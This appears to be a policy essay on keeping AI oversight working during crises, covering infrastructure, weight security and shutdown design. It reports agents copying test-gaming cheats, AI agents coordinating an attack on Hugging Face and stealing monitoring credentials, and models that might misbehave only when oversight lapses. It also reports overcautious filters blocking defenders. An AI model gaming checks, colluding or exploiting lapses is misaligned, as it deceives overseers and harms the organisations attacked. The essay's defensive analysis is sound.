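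If safeguards do little to keep the risk low, losing them for a day should not raise it much. But capabilities are growing quickly, and as they grow, safety will depend more on safeguards, so a lapse will matter more.

### How cheating spreads between agents

When one agent finds a way past a check, many others can use it too. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. They solved 37 correctly in just under an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automated grader, the exploit spread through a shared library, and the group "solved" the other 34 problems in 27 minutes.

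That was a single run, so it can't show what made the other agents join in. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. In many experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected.

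| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7 per cent |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4 per cent |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94 per cent |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them | 34 per cent |

Agents responded to signs of what the system would tolerate. Of 68 agents that worked alone and learned only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents still cheated when nobody had yet marked the cheat, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed it as accepted.

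If a check fails on Monday and engineers repair it on Tuesday, the work it wrongly accepted may keep influencing agents until somebody removes it. This resembles Copenhagen in 1944, where other people began robbing after seeing robbers succeed.

Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256, each with one planted cheater, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, and 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The habit therefore seems to last within a conversation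 and mostly fade outside it.

The experiments have important limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem, about 80 per cent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and none of the agents attacked an outside organisation. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which model copies more may depend on the setting.

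In July, AI agents encouraged one another to attack Hugging Face. One hesitated because nobody had asked it to, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. That figure probably overstates how persuasive the agents were. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also describes some agents that refused to take part and a few that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

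### Why copies could act at the same moment

Copies of one model can share tendencies as well as blind spots, so they can act together without exchanging messages. If an event they can all see makes one copy more likely to break a rule, it probably does the same to the others. The event could be an error message from a failed monitor or wrongly accepted work in a shared record.

If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1 per cent chance of abusing a lapse in oversight, about ten will do so, and the chance that even 50 will is negligible. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that 1,000 copies of an AI model all share a hidden tendency to abuse lapses, the average is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no copy acts and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. A long record without incidents would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety for the copies than for the employees,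 especially if few real lapses had occurred.

Real copies are less uniform than this, and the refusals in July show that agents can respond differently to the same message board. But Vaid's results show how far a shared cue can shift a whole group's behavior, even when the model and rules stay the same.

### Would an agent wait?

Christiano's 2019 essay described AI systems that behave well until a crisis makes it safe to stop. His later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), suggests how training might produce something similar. If people catch a system misbehaving and penalise it, the system may learn to behave well, or it may learn only to avoid misbehaviour that people are likely to detect. Christiano thought it unclear which it would learn.

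A system that had learned the second lesson could behave well whenever oversight worked and badly whenever it saw that oversight had stopped, without needing to plan or be patient. Until a lapse came, its record would look the same as that of a system that had learned to behave well. Models may also act differently when they believe they are being tested, so good test results do not rule out such a system. But a lack of evidence is not a reason to believe that such systems exist, and in the same talk Christiano expected clear experimental evidence to appear first if the problem was real.

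Agents that deliberately wait for a lapse in oversight face several practical obstacles. One is that they need power and computing as much as monitors do, so a disaster that shuts down a data centre may stop both. This is a strong objection to scenarios that begin with physical destruction, but a much weaker one to those that begin with a backlog of alerts, a wrong setting or a faulty update to a monitor, because agents can keep running through all of these.

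Crises also make people more alert, and a company under attack may suspend its agents as a precaution. But people mostly watch for the problem they already know about, as OpenAI's staff did after the outage in early July.

The most serious obstacle to exploiting a lapse is that the agent may not know it has occurred. An agent sees only the files, messages and results its task gives it, and recent agents have badly misjudged their situation. The agents in July spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. An agent that mistakes a working safeguard for a failed one could get caught. If it would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, acting makes sense only when it is more than 90 per cent sure that the lapse is real.

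That calculation assumes the agent has something to lose. In July, some agents recruited others that had little working time left and persuaded them to risk their tasks for the group. An agent whose run is about to end has little reason to fear discovery. It also can't wait for a crisis next month unless it can pass its aim on to later agents. The July agents did pass work to newcomers through the message board, and they held off when a coordinator asked them to wait while it prepared to copy data. They could wait briefly for a signal from one another, but they were not waiting for oversight to fail.

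Christiano has since become far more worried. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could not stop them. Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September, puts the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If the two figures cover the same period, Christiano thinks that even such systems would probably not take over within the year.

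These are one expert's judgments, and they concern takeover in general more than the use of lapses. The lectures addressed crises with a different emphasis from the 2019 essay. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that if a government tried to shut AI down, an AI system could create confusion about what was happening. The public might not know whether to blame AI, the government or a technology company. A system that could do this could also worsen an emergency or start one itself, so it would not have to wait for one.

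AI companies are more sceptical. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one knows about. OpenAI describes the July incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages between agents. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts provides some evidence that such incidents are rare.

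Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, and Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. "Outlier" is also a doubtful description, since OpenAI itself found that out-of-bounds probing and serious unauthorised communication had both increased during training. Anthropic is less confident about lapses. A tendency to misbehave only when oversight fails would depend on context, and for hidden misalignment of that kind Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation of its report that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

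## Which protections for computing infrastructure must survive a crisis?

An AI company can do without most of its computing in a crisis, and may be safer with much of it switched off. But people must still be able to stop its models, find out what they have done and keep anyone from copying their weights. Nuclear plants, power grids and telephone networks offer tested ways to keep a few vital functions working when the rest fail. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed that a disaster can exceed what such planning allowed for.

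### A short list

A protection is essential if losing it, when everything else at the company is already degraded, would let serious harm go unstopped or unseen. A day-long outage of a chat service costs money but doesn't help an attacker. Training runs, new releases and outside evaluations can also wait. Seven protections meet this test and must keep working throughout a crisis.

| What must remain true | What it depends on | How a crisis can remove it | Established practice |
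|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can halt AI workloads | a list of what runs where, and a way to log in | an outage locks responders out | emergency stops on machinery; little that is specific to AI |
| Accounts and keys stay under control | people who can grant and revoke access | staff share passwords or skip approvals | sealed emergency accounts, two-person approval |
| Logs stay intact and separate | storage outside the system that the logs describe | one fire or intruder reaches both | copies on separate machines |
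| Alerts reach a person | phone networks and a staffed rota | congestion, dead batteries, evacuation | priority calling, a second alarm station |
| Model weights stay in custody | a record of every copy, restricted access | staff copy weights in a hurry to save them | security levels for weights |
| Data centres keep power, cooling and guards | fuel, water, roads and staff | war, fire, flood | backup generators, restart plans |
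| Defenders keep working tools | AI models and computers they are allowed to use | a provider fails or its filters block the work | access approved in advance, a model on their own machines |

Most of the practices in the last column appear in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. A company could follow it closely and still not know which controls must keep working after the others fail.

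Partial failures are more dangerous for oversight than total ones. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) notes that an attack on transformers can damage a grid's equipment but leave its monitoring and control working, while a cyberattack can stop operators from monitoring and controlling undamaged equipment. Losing only the log-in service or the alarm system in a data centre could likewise leave AI agents running with nobody in control.

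### Stopping workloads and controlling access

Responders can halt only the workloads they can find, and in July OpenAI's staff at first missed one version of the experimental model. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. Responders will need a backup way to access those tools when the usual one fails.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows how hard it can be to restore systems quickly while keeping their protections in place. A faulty command during maintenance disconnected the company's data centres from one another and from the internet. The engineers' separate emergency network was also down, so they had to travel to the data centres, where the locks and hardened equipment meant to keep intruders out slowed the repairs. Facebook's services were unavailable for about six hours.

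Many companies keep a sealed "break-glass" account for emergencies. It doesn't rely on the usual log-in service, and using it sets off an alarm. These accounts are tempting targets because they normally have very broad permissions. For AI oversight, a company could create one that can only stop workloads and revoke keys. An attacker who stole it could cause an expensive outage, but couldn't use it to read the weights or start new agents.

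Requiring two people to approve an action protects against a dishonest employee, but in a disaster the second person may be unreachable. Suppose four people are authorised to halt agents, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being reachable. At least one will be reachable more than 99 per cent of the time, but at least two only 92 per cent of the time. With just two authorised people, the chance of reaching both falls to 49 per cent. These figures assume that people become unreachable independently, which is unlikely if they all live in the same city and it floods.

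It makes sense to let one person stop AI workloads but require two people to restart them or copy model weights. Stopping a workload by mistake wastes time and money, but it may be impossible to undo a mistaken copy.

Revoking a shared key also cuts off everyone who is using it properly. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for an internal software service until the company began removing it in early July. Separate keys take more work to manage, but they let responders cut off one group of agents without stopping the rest of the company, so responders have less reason to hesitate before revoking one.

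### Getting alerts to people

The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada began when a tree caused a short circuit. Within hours it grew into the largest in US history, which the National Academies attribute to two software errors that kept operators from seeing the state of the grid clearly. Operators at one Ohio utility did not know that their alarm system had stopped, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

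Engineers guard against this with a "heartbeat", a signal that a monitor sends at regular intervals while it is running. If the signal stops, a separate system raises an alarm. A running monitor can still miss trouble, so staff also need to test it with harmless cases that it should detect.

Security rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2009 required nuclear plants to have two alarm stations, designed so that no single act of sabotage could disable both. The surviving station had to be able to detect and assess alarms, direct the response and call for outside help. Backup power for the alarms had to be in a specially protected area of the plant. An AI company could likewise keep a small second monitoring site with its own power, log-in system and staff. That site would need only the functions that the nuclear rules require of a surviving station.

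An alert also has to reach someone. Operators of critical infrastructure can apply for CISA services that give authorised users' calls priority when landline or mobile networks are congested, and for another that gives priority to repairing important circuits. Priority doesn't help where the network has no power. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, mobile coverage faded over several hours as backup batteries ran down. Staff can use satellite phones instead if they have charged them and know whom to call.

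Responders also need a way to talk outside the company's network, because an intruder who can read internal messages can learn their plans. The AI agents in the July incident obtained the credentials of a security monitoring tool, so this is a realistic concern with AI agents.

Logs need similar separation. The safest arrangement is a copy on separate machines in another location that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. The copy can't stop an attack in progress, but it lets investigators establish later what happened, which matters most when other safeguards were down. It needs protection too, because logs of AI activity can contain customers' data and stolen passwords.

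### Data centres in war and fire

Early in March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power. Water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are separate enough to survive an ordinary fire or power failure in a neighbouring zone. Its main storage service can lose one whole zone and keep working. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, the service in the Emirates survived the loss of one zone but failed when a second went down hours later. The third zone stayed up, although Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* notes that some services there had problems because they relied on the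 damaged zones.

DroneXL counted 110 affected services across the two regions, including customers' monitoring tool and management console. Some customers therefore lost computing and the means of controlling it at the same time. They also lacked information, because AWS did not confirm the strikes until nearly 36 hours after it first reported disruption, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

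The damage lasted much longer than a typical cloud outage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. DroneXL argues that the storage service had no design flaw, because AWS built it to survive the loss of one zone, not two. That is fair to the engineers, but a war is a shared cause of failure that can reach every zone in a region, so copies that must survive a war need to be in another region.

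These accounts describe lost services and data but no attacks on AI systems during the confusion. Still, an evacuation could open an attack window. AWS urged customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. A company that moved model weights under such pressure might send them over unfamiliar routes to a site with fewer guards, and lose track of a copy. The company can reduce this risk by choosing and securing the second site beforehand.

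Backup equipment can cause a disaster. On 26 September 2025, batteries for emergency power caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving them. The fire took more than 600 government systems offline and destroyed a storage service that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. The government had no other copy of those files because it had judged the service too large to back up.

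### Power, guards and the order of restart

Control infrastructure needs far less electricity than the AI models it controls. Suppose it uses 2 per cent of a site's power, and the site has enough fuel to run everything for 24 hours. If staff shut down the AI chips and keep only the control systems running, the same fuel could last up to 50 days. In practice it would run out sooner, since large generators waste fuel at low loads and some cooling must continue. A small separate generator would avoid much of that waste.

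Restarting safely also takes planning. Most power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators designate some that can start on their own, a capability called black start. These supply power to larger stations, and operators reconnect customers in stages, because adding too much demand at once could bring the grid down again. American reliability standards require operators to test black-start stations at least every three years.

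Oversight systems can have the same circular dependence. The log-in service may need a key store that staff can reach only after logging in. A restart plan should expose such loops and put AI agents last:

1. Restore power, a trusted log-in service and the emergency keys.
2. Start the logs and confirm that they record events.
3. Start the monitors and send them test cases.
4. Confirm that an alert reaches a person who can halt the agents.
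5. Restart the agents, a few at a time.

Pressure to restart quickly can be strong. After an earthquake in 2011, the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia stayed offline for more than ten weeks while its owner assessed the damage and the regulator approved a restart. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after responders found signs of a break-in on 5 July 2026. A software company would rarely need ten weeks, but the nuclear procedure, unlike OpenAI's, had the advantage of requiring an outside body to agree that the plant was ready.

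Some emergencies force people to relax security. Firefighters may need to pass a locked gate, and guards may have to leave a post in a hurricane. The 2009 nuclear rules let a plant suspend security measures when it had to act immediately to protect the public, or to protect its guards in severe weather. A licensed senior operator had to approve each suspension first, and the plant had to report it and restore the measures as soon as conditions permitted. AI companies could copy this arrangement, which makes a named person responsible for each exception and keeps exceptions from becoming permanent through neglect.

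### Security levels for model weights

Most current work on protecting weights builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The lowest two should stop amateurs and opportunistic criminals.

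| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | major criminal groups and dishonest insiders | 2 | guards or locks at data centres at all times |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 | monitoring logs protected by hardware |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | no means of recovering a lost key |

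RAND focused on theft and did not address keeping models available, so a company could meet RAND's security levels and still be unable to control its systems in a power cut. Some measures make recovery harder. If nobody can recover a lost key, a thief can't trick the help desk into replacing it, but a fire that destroys the key may also make the weights unreadable. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of availability. For example, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault.

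*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of detailed requirements for the highest security level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and state support. The design keeps model weights in enclaves, which are small isolated parts of a network with no outside connection. It requires two people to be present in the most sensitive areas, and it sends data between sites through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

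Unlike RAND, Thiergart and colleagues include availability among their aims. But each enclave must sit in a single facility, which makes it easier to guard and also easier to destroy with one strike. A second enclave elsewhere would solve this but add another copy of the model to protect. Losing the only copy would waste an enormous investment, whereas a stolen copy could put the model permanently beyond anyone's oversight. A company that fears theft more than loss has reason to keep few copies. Even so, two well-guarded enclaves are probably better than one plus an improvised evacuation.

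The draft includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which is particularly useful in a crisis because it works with nobody on duty. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, copying them all would take about 23 days. A thief left undisturbed for a 62-hour weekend could take only about 11 per cent. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, with some considering them highly effective and compatible with normal use, and others ineffective and very disruptive.

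The experts disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on guarded buildings, secure chips and other measures that take years to prepare, because a company can't add them once a crisis has begun.

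The draft does not yet include measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to steal their own weights, although many defences against spies would also help against them. Protecting weights also leaves other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the techniques behind AI models, some of which a person could reveal in a short conversation.

In July 2026, OpenAI had to secure model weights under pressure. It moved the weights of the experimental model's family into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began changing their encryption keys. Laws are starting to require some protection. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large AI developers to protect weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

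### When defenders' own tools refuse to work

When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models over the internet, which meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face reported that the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

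The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

Here one safeguard interfered with another. The filters behaved roughly as their makers intended, since companies accept some wrongly blocked requests to stop more attacks. The Stack's *Hugging Face hacked* quotes Anthropic acknowledging in June that it had deliberately set its filters to block some probably harmless requests. Looser filters for everyone would also help attackers, and Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

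Approving defenders in advance is a better compromise. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers. The higher tier gives partners a more advanced cybersecurity model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, that model readily complies with requests for authorised research on software flaws. OpenAI also argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments should help defenders get advanced AI, though it would profit from that policy.

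Approval to use a hosted model doesn't help if the provider is offline, the responder's account is locked, or the investigation concerns the provider's own model. A local model avoids those problems but needs expensive hardware, regular updates and staff who know how to use it. It may also be less capable than the best hosted models. For a company that oversees AI agents, having both hosted and local models is worth the cost. Testing the local model on old incidents lets staff learn what it misses.

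### Why the controls need to be independent

OpenAI concluded from the July incident that defenders need several overlapping controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, each independent of the others. Prevention keeps an agent within its permitted environment, detection reveals that it has got out, and mitigation limits the damage, for instance by revoking its keys. If a single administrator account can change the network restrictions, delete the logs and disable the stop tool, whoever controls that account can defeat all three.

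OpenAI is isolating risky workloads at two levels, the individual test environment and the wider computing cluster. It is also adding controls to keep workloads from changing their own network limits. The company tells defenders to assume that AI models may attack the oversight systems themselves, so those systems need their own monitors and protection.

OpenAI reasons that agents would have to get past all the independent controls at once. This is somewhat optimistic, because an agent that gets past prevention can do harm before the other controls take effect.

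Controls that fail independently under one threat may fail together under another. Two firewalls from different suppliers are unlikely to share a software flaw, but if they are in the same room, one fire could destroy both. A company should check each group of controls for shared dependencies, including location, power, administrator accounts, suppliers and staff. Removing one shared dependency can reduce risk more than adding another control.

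### Cost and realistic testing

The cheapest protections on the list are among the most useful. A current inventory of workloads, a sealed account that can stop them, a separate copy of the logs and a tested list of phone numbers cost little compared with a data centre. A second monitoring site costs more, mainly because it needs trained staff. SL5 could require new buildings and different chips, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that it might make it impractical to train a model across several distant sites.

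The delay that protections cause is often a greater burden than the equipment they require. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026). Companies that compete on speed will be reluctant to accept such pauses often. RAND's experts likewise disagreed most about measures that would slow work or make collaboration harder.

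This suggests starting with the ability to halt workloads, control keys and reach people, while also working on weight security because parts of it take years. Protecting whole data centres against military attack is much harder to justify for oversight alone. The Emirates is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A second control site in another country would probably protect oversight at far lower cost.

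These protections are hard to test realistically because switching off the monitors while agents are running opens an attack window. Pausing the agents first is safer, but the drill then lacks the flood of alerts that responders would face in a crisis. Facebook regularly rehearsed major failures before its 2021 outage, yet its engineers wrote afterwards that they had never simulated losing the network that connects all its data centres.

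Nuclear regulators have come closer to realistic tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long sent mock attackers to each plant at least once every three years. Plants know the dates in advance for safety reasons, so the exercises test guards who are expecting an attack. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to challenge its defences. This could find technical weaknesses that a scheduled inspection would miss, but it could not show whether staff can respond during a blackout.

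A few successful drills are also weak evidence. A backup that fails one time in ten will still pass five drills in a row 59 per cent of the time. A company would need 59 successes in a row, or almost five years of monthly drills, to be 95 per cent confident that a backup fails less than one time in twenty. Automated checks can run that many tests of simple functions, such as whether a key can be revoked or a test alert reaches a phone. OpenAI recommends using AI agents to test important protections continuously, because small changes to a system can open unintended gaps.

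Full exercises with people will always be rarer than automated checks, so they should cover what those checks can't. The organisers could pause the agents, replay alerts from an old incident, and pick at random which site is out of action and which staff aren't allowed to answer their phones.

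## Should AI systems stop when their oversight stops?

A company that runs AI agents needs to decide in advance which of them should stop if their monitors fail. Stopping is usually right for experimental agents that can run code and reach other computers, because a break-in would do far more harm than losing a few hours of research. But if a hospital depends on AI during a disaster, a sudden stop could do more harm than a few hours without monitoring.

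### Vaults, fire exits and nuclear weapons

An AI system fails closed if it stops when it loses a safeguard, and fails open if it carries on. Engineers use the same terms for locks. A bank vault fails closed because it stays locked when the power fails, while many electrically locked fire exits fail open because they unlock. The vault may shut out honest staff and the exit may let a thief escape, so the right choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

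According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always work when the president authorises its use and must never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, as War on the Rocks explains. An extra lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but it could also block an authorised launch after a surprise attack. According to a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the military commands responsible for the weapons had been "asked to do the impossible".

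AI oversight involves a milder version of this conflict. Suppose two independent monitors each work 99 per cent of the time. If agents may run only while both monitors work, they will stop for about seven days a year. If one monitor is enough, they will stop for less than an hour a year but will run for about seven days with only one monitor working.

Locking a nuclear weapon causes little disruption from day to day because the weapon normally sits unused, but an AI service may be in use around the clock, so every needless stop affects somebody.

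### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop when its software failed on 1 August 2012. Knight had left an old, unused function in the system that sent its orders to the market. Staff then installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders triggered the old function. The system no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

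Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It had been trying to fill just 212 customer orders, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator.

Knight had not connected its risk-monitoring tool to the software that sent orders. Trading did not stop automatically when the firm passed its own limits, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, and orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. The system had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

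An automatic stop might have halted Knight's trading for a morning. The case is strong evidence for giving monitors the power to stop fast systems. It is weaker evidence about what to do when a monitor fails, because Knight's problem was that its monitor couldn't stop anything. An AI company may also struggle to define a limit for agents comparable to the dollar limit a trading firm can set.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

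After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that favours stopping when staff are in doubt. They must pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own announcements, people decide whether to pause. OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

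The alert also takes time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that starts with quick checks of a model's internal activity and passes possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If both stages took their full time, the activity could continue for an hour. At Knight, even a half-hour deadline that began when the market opened would have expired two-thirds of the way through the 45 minutes.

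The rule applies when a monitor raises an alert, so it does not cover a monitor that has stopped reporting. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. This implies that such work should not run unmonitored, but neither announcement explains what happens if the monitor fails partway through.

Whether agents stop when their monitor fails can depend on how engineers connect it. If each action needs the monitor's approval, agents stop when the monitor does. But if actions go ahead unless the monitor blocks them, a broken monitor lets everything through.

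### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want to build the stop into AI chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit controls a part of the chip that it needs to work properly, and permission runs out unless somebody renews it:

1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authority, such as a regulator.
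2. The authority returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of computing.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit blocks its part of the chip when none is left.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a remote stop command. An expiring permission avoids this weakness, because the owner can't extend it by blocking messages if an authority refuses to renew it.

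Petrie is mainly concerned with unauthorised use of chips, but an authority could also make renewal depend on working oversight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests linking renewal to conditions such as chips reporting their activity or location.

These licences would probably last too long to stop agents during short failures of oversight. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, so that operators have time to restore communications or deliver new licences by hand. Shorter licences would stop agents sooner, but more network faults would cause shutdowns. If the authority lost every copy of its signing keys, the chips would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places.

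None of this is ready for use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and found that enforcement built into chips was among the least mature. It cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which Petrie's design relies on, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which suggests it would not be in wide use until the 2030s.

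Firmware updates might add licences to existing chips sooner, but *Mechanisms to Verify* describes them as very unlikely to hold up against a state adversary. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says older chips would remain in use outside any such system for a long time.

American lawmakers are closer to requiring location checks on chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips, but it would not require chips to stop when a permission expires. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

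The semiconductor industry's trade group has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, privately told him it could meet them. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed the act among three bills likely to be added to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed it.

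A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated ways to restrict an AI chip's use of its fast memory. The most effective method reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. At a fifth of normal speed, two hours of computing would take ten, which gives people more time to investigate. An attack that spent most of its time waiting for other computers would slow down less. Ma and Forzani prefer slowing the chip to shutting it down completely, which would also interrupt harmless work and create a single point of failure.

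### When stopping does harm

A cautious design can make an emergency worse, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis in December 2025. A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

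Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Axios warned in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews in an earthquake or fire. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so they could proceed more decisively. That may well be safer at a junction, but it also shows how disruptive stops can lead a company to rely less on human checks.

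Hospitals and emergency services could face a similar problem if they came to depend on AI to sort patients or calls. A disaster would increase their workload just as the AI stopped. Cyber defenders also need AI most during an attack. Hugging Face's investigators had already lost time in July when commercial models refused their requests.

One rule does not suit every system, because the harm done by stopping and the harm it might prevent both vary. If stopping causes a loss *C* and serious harm would cause a loss *H*, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of that harm during the lapse is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. Suppose that pausing a research project costs $1 million and a break-in would cost $500 million. The company should then pause if the chance of a break-in is greater than 0.2 per cent. If stopping a hospital's system would do half as much harm as the failure that stopping is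 meant to prevent, the chance of that failure would have to exceed 50 per cent to justify stopping.

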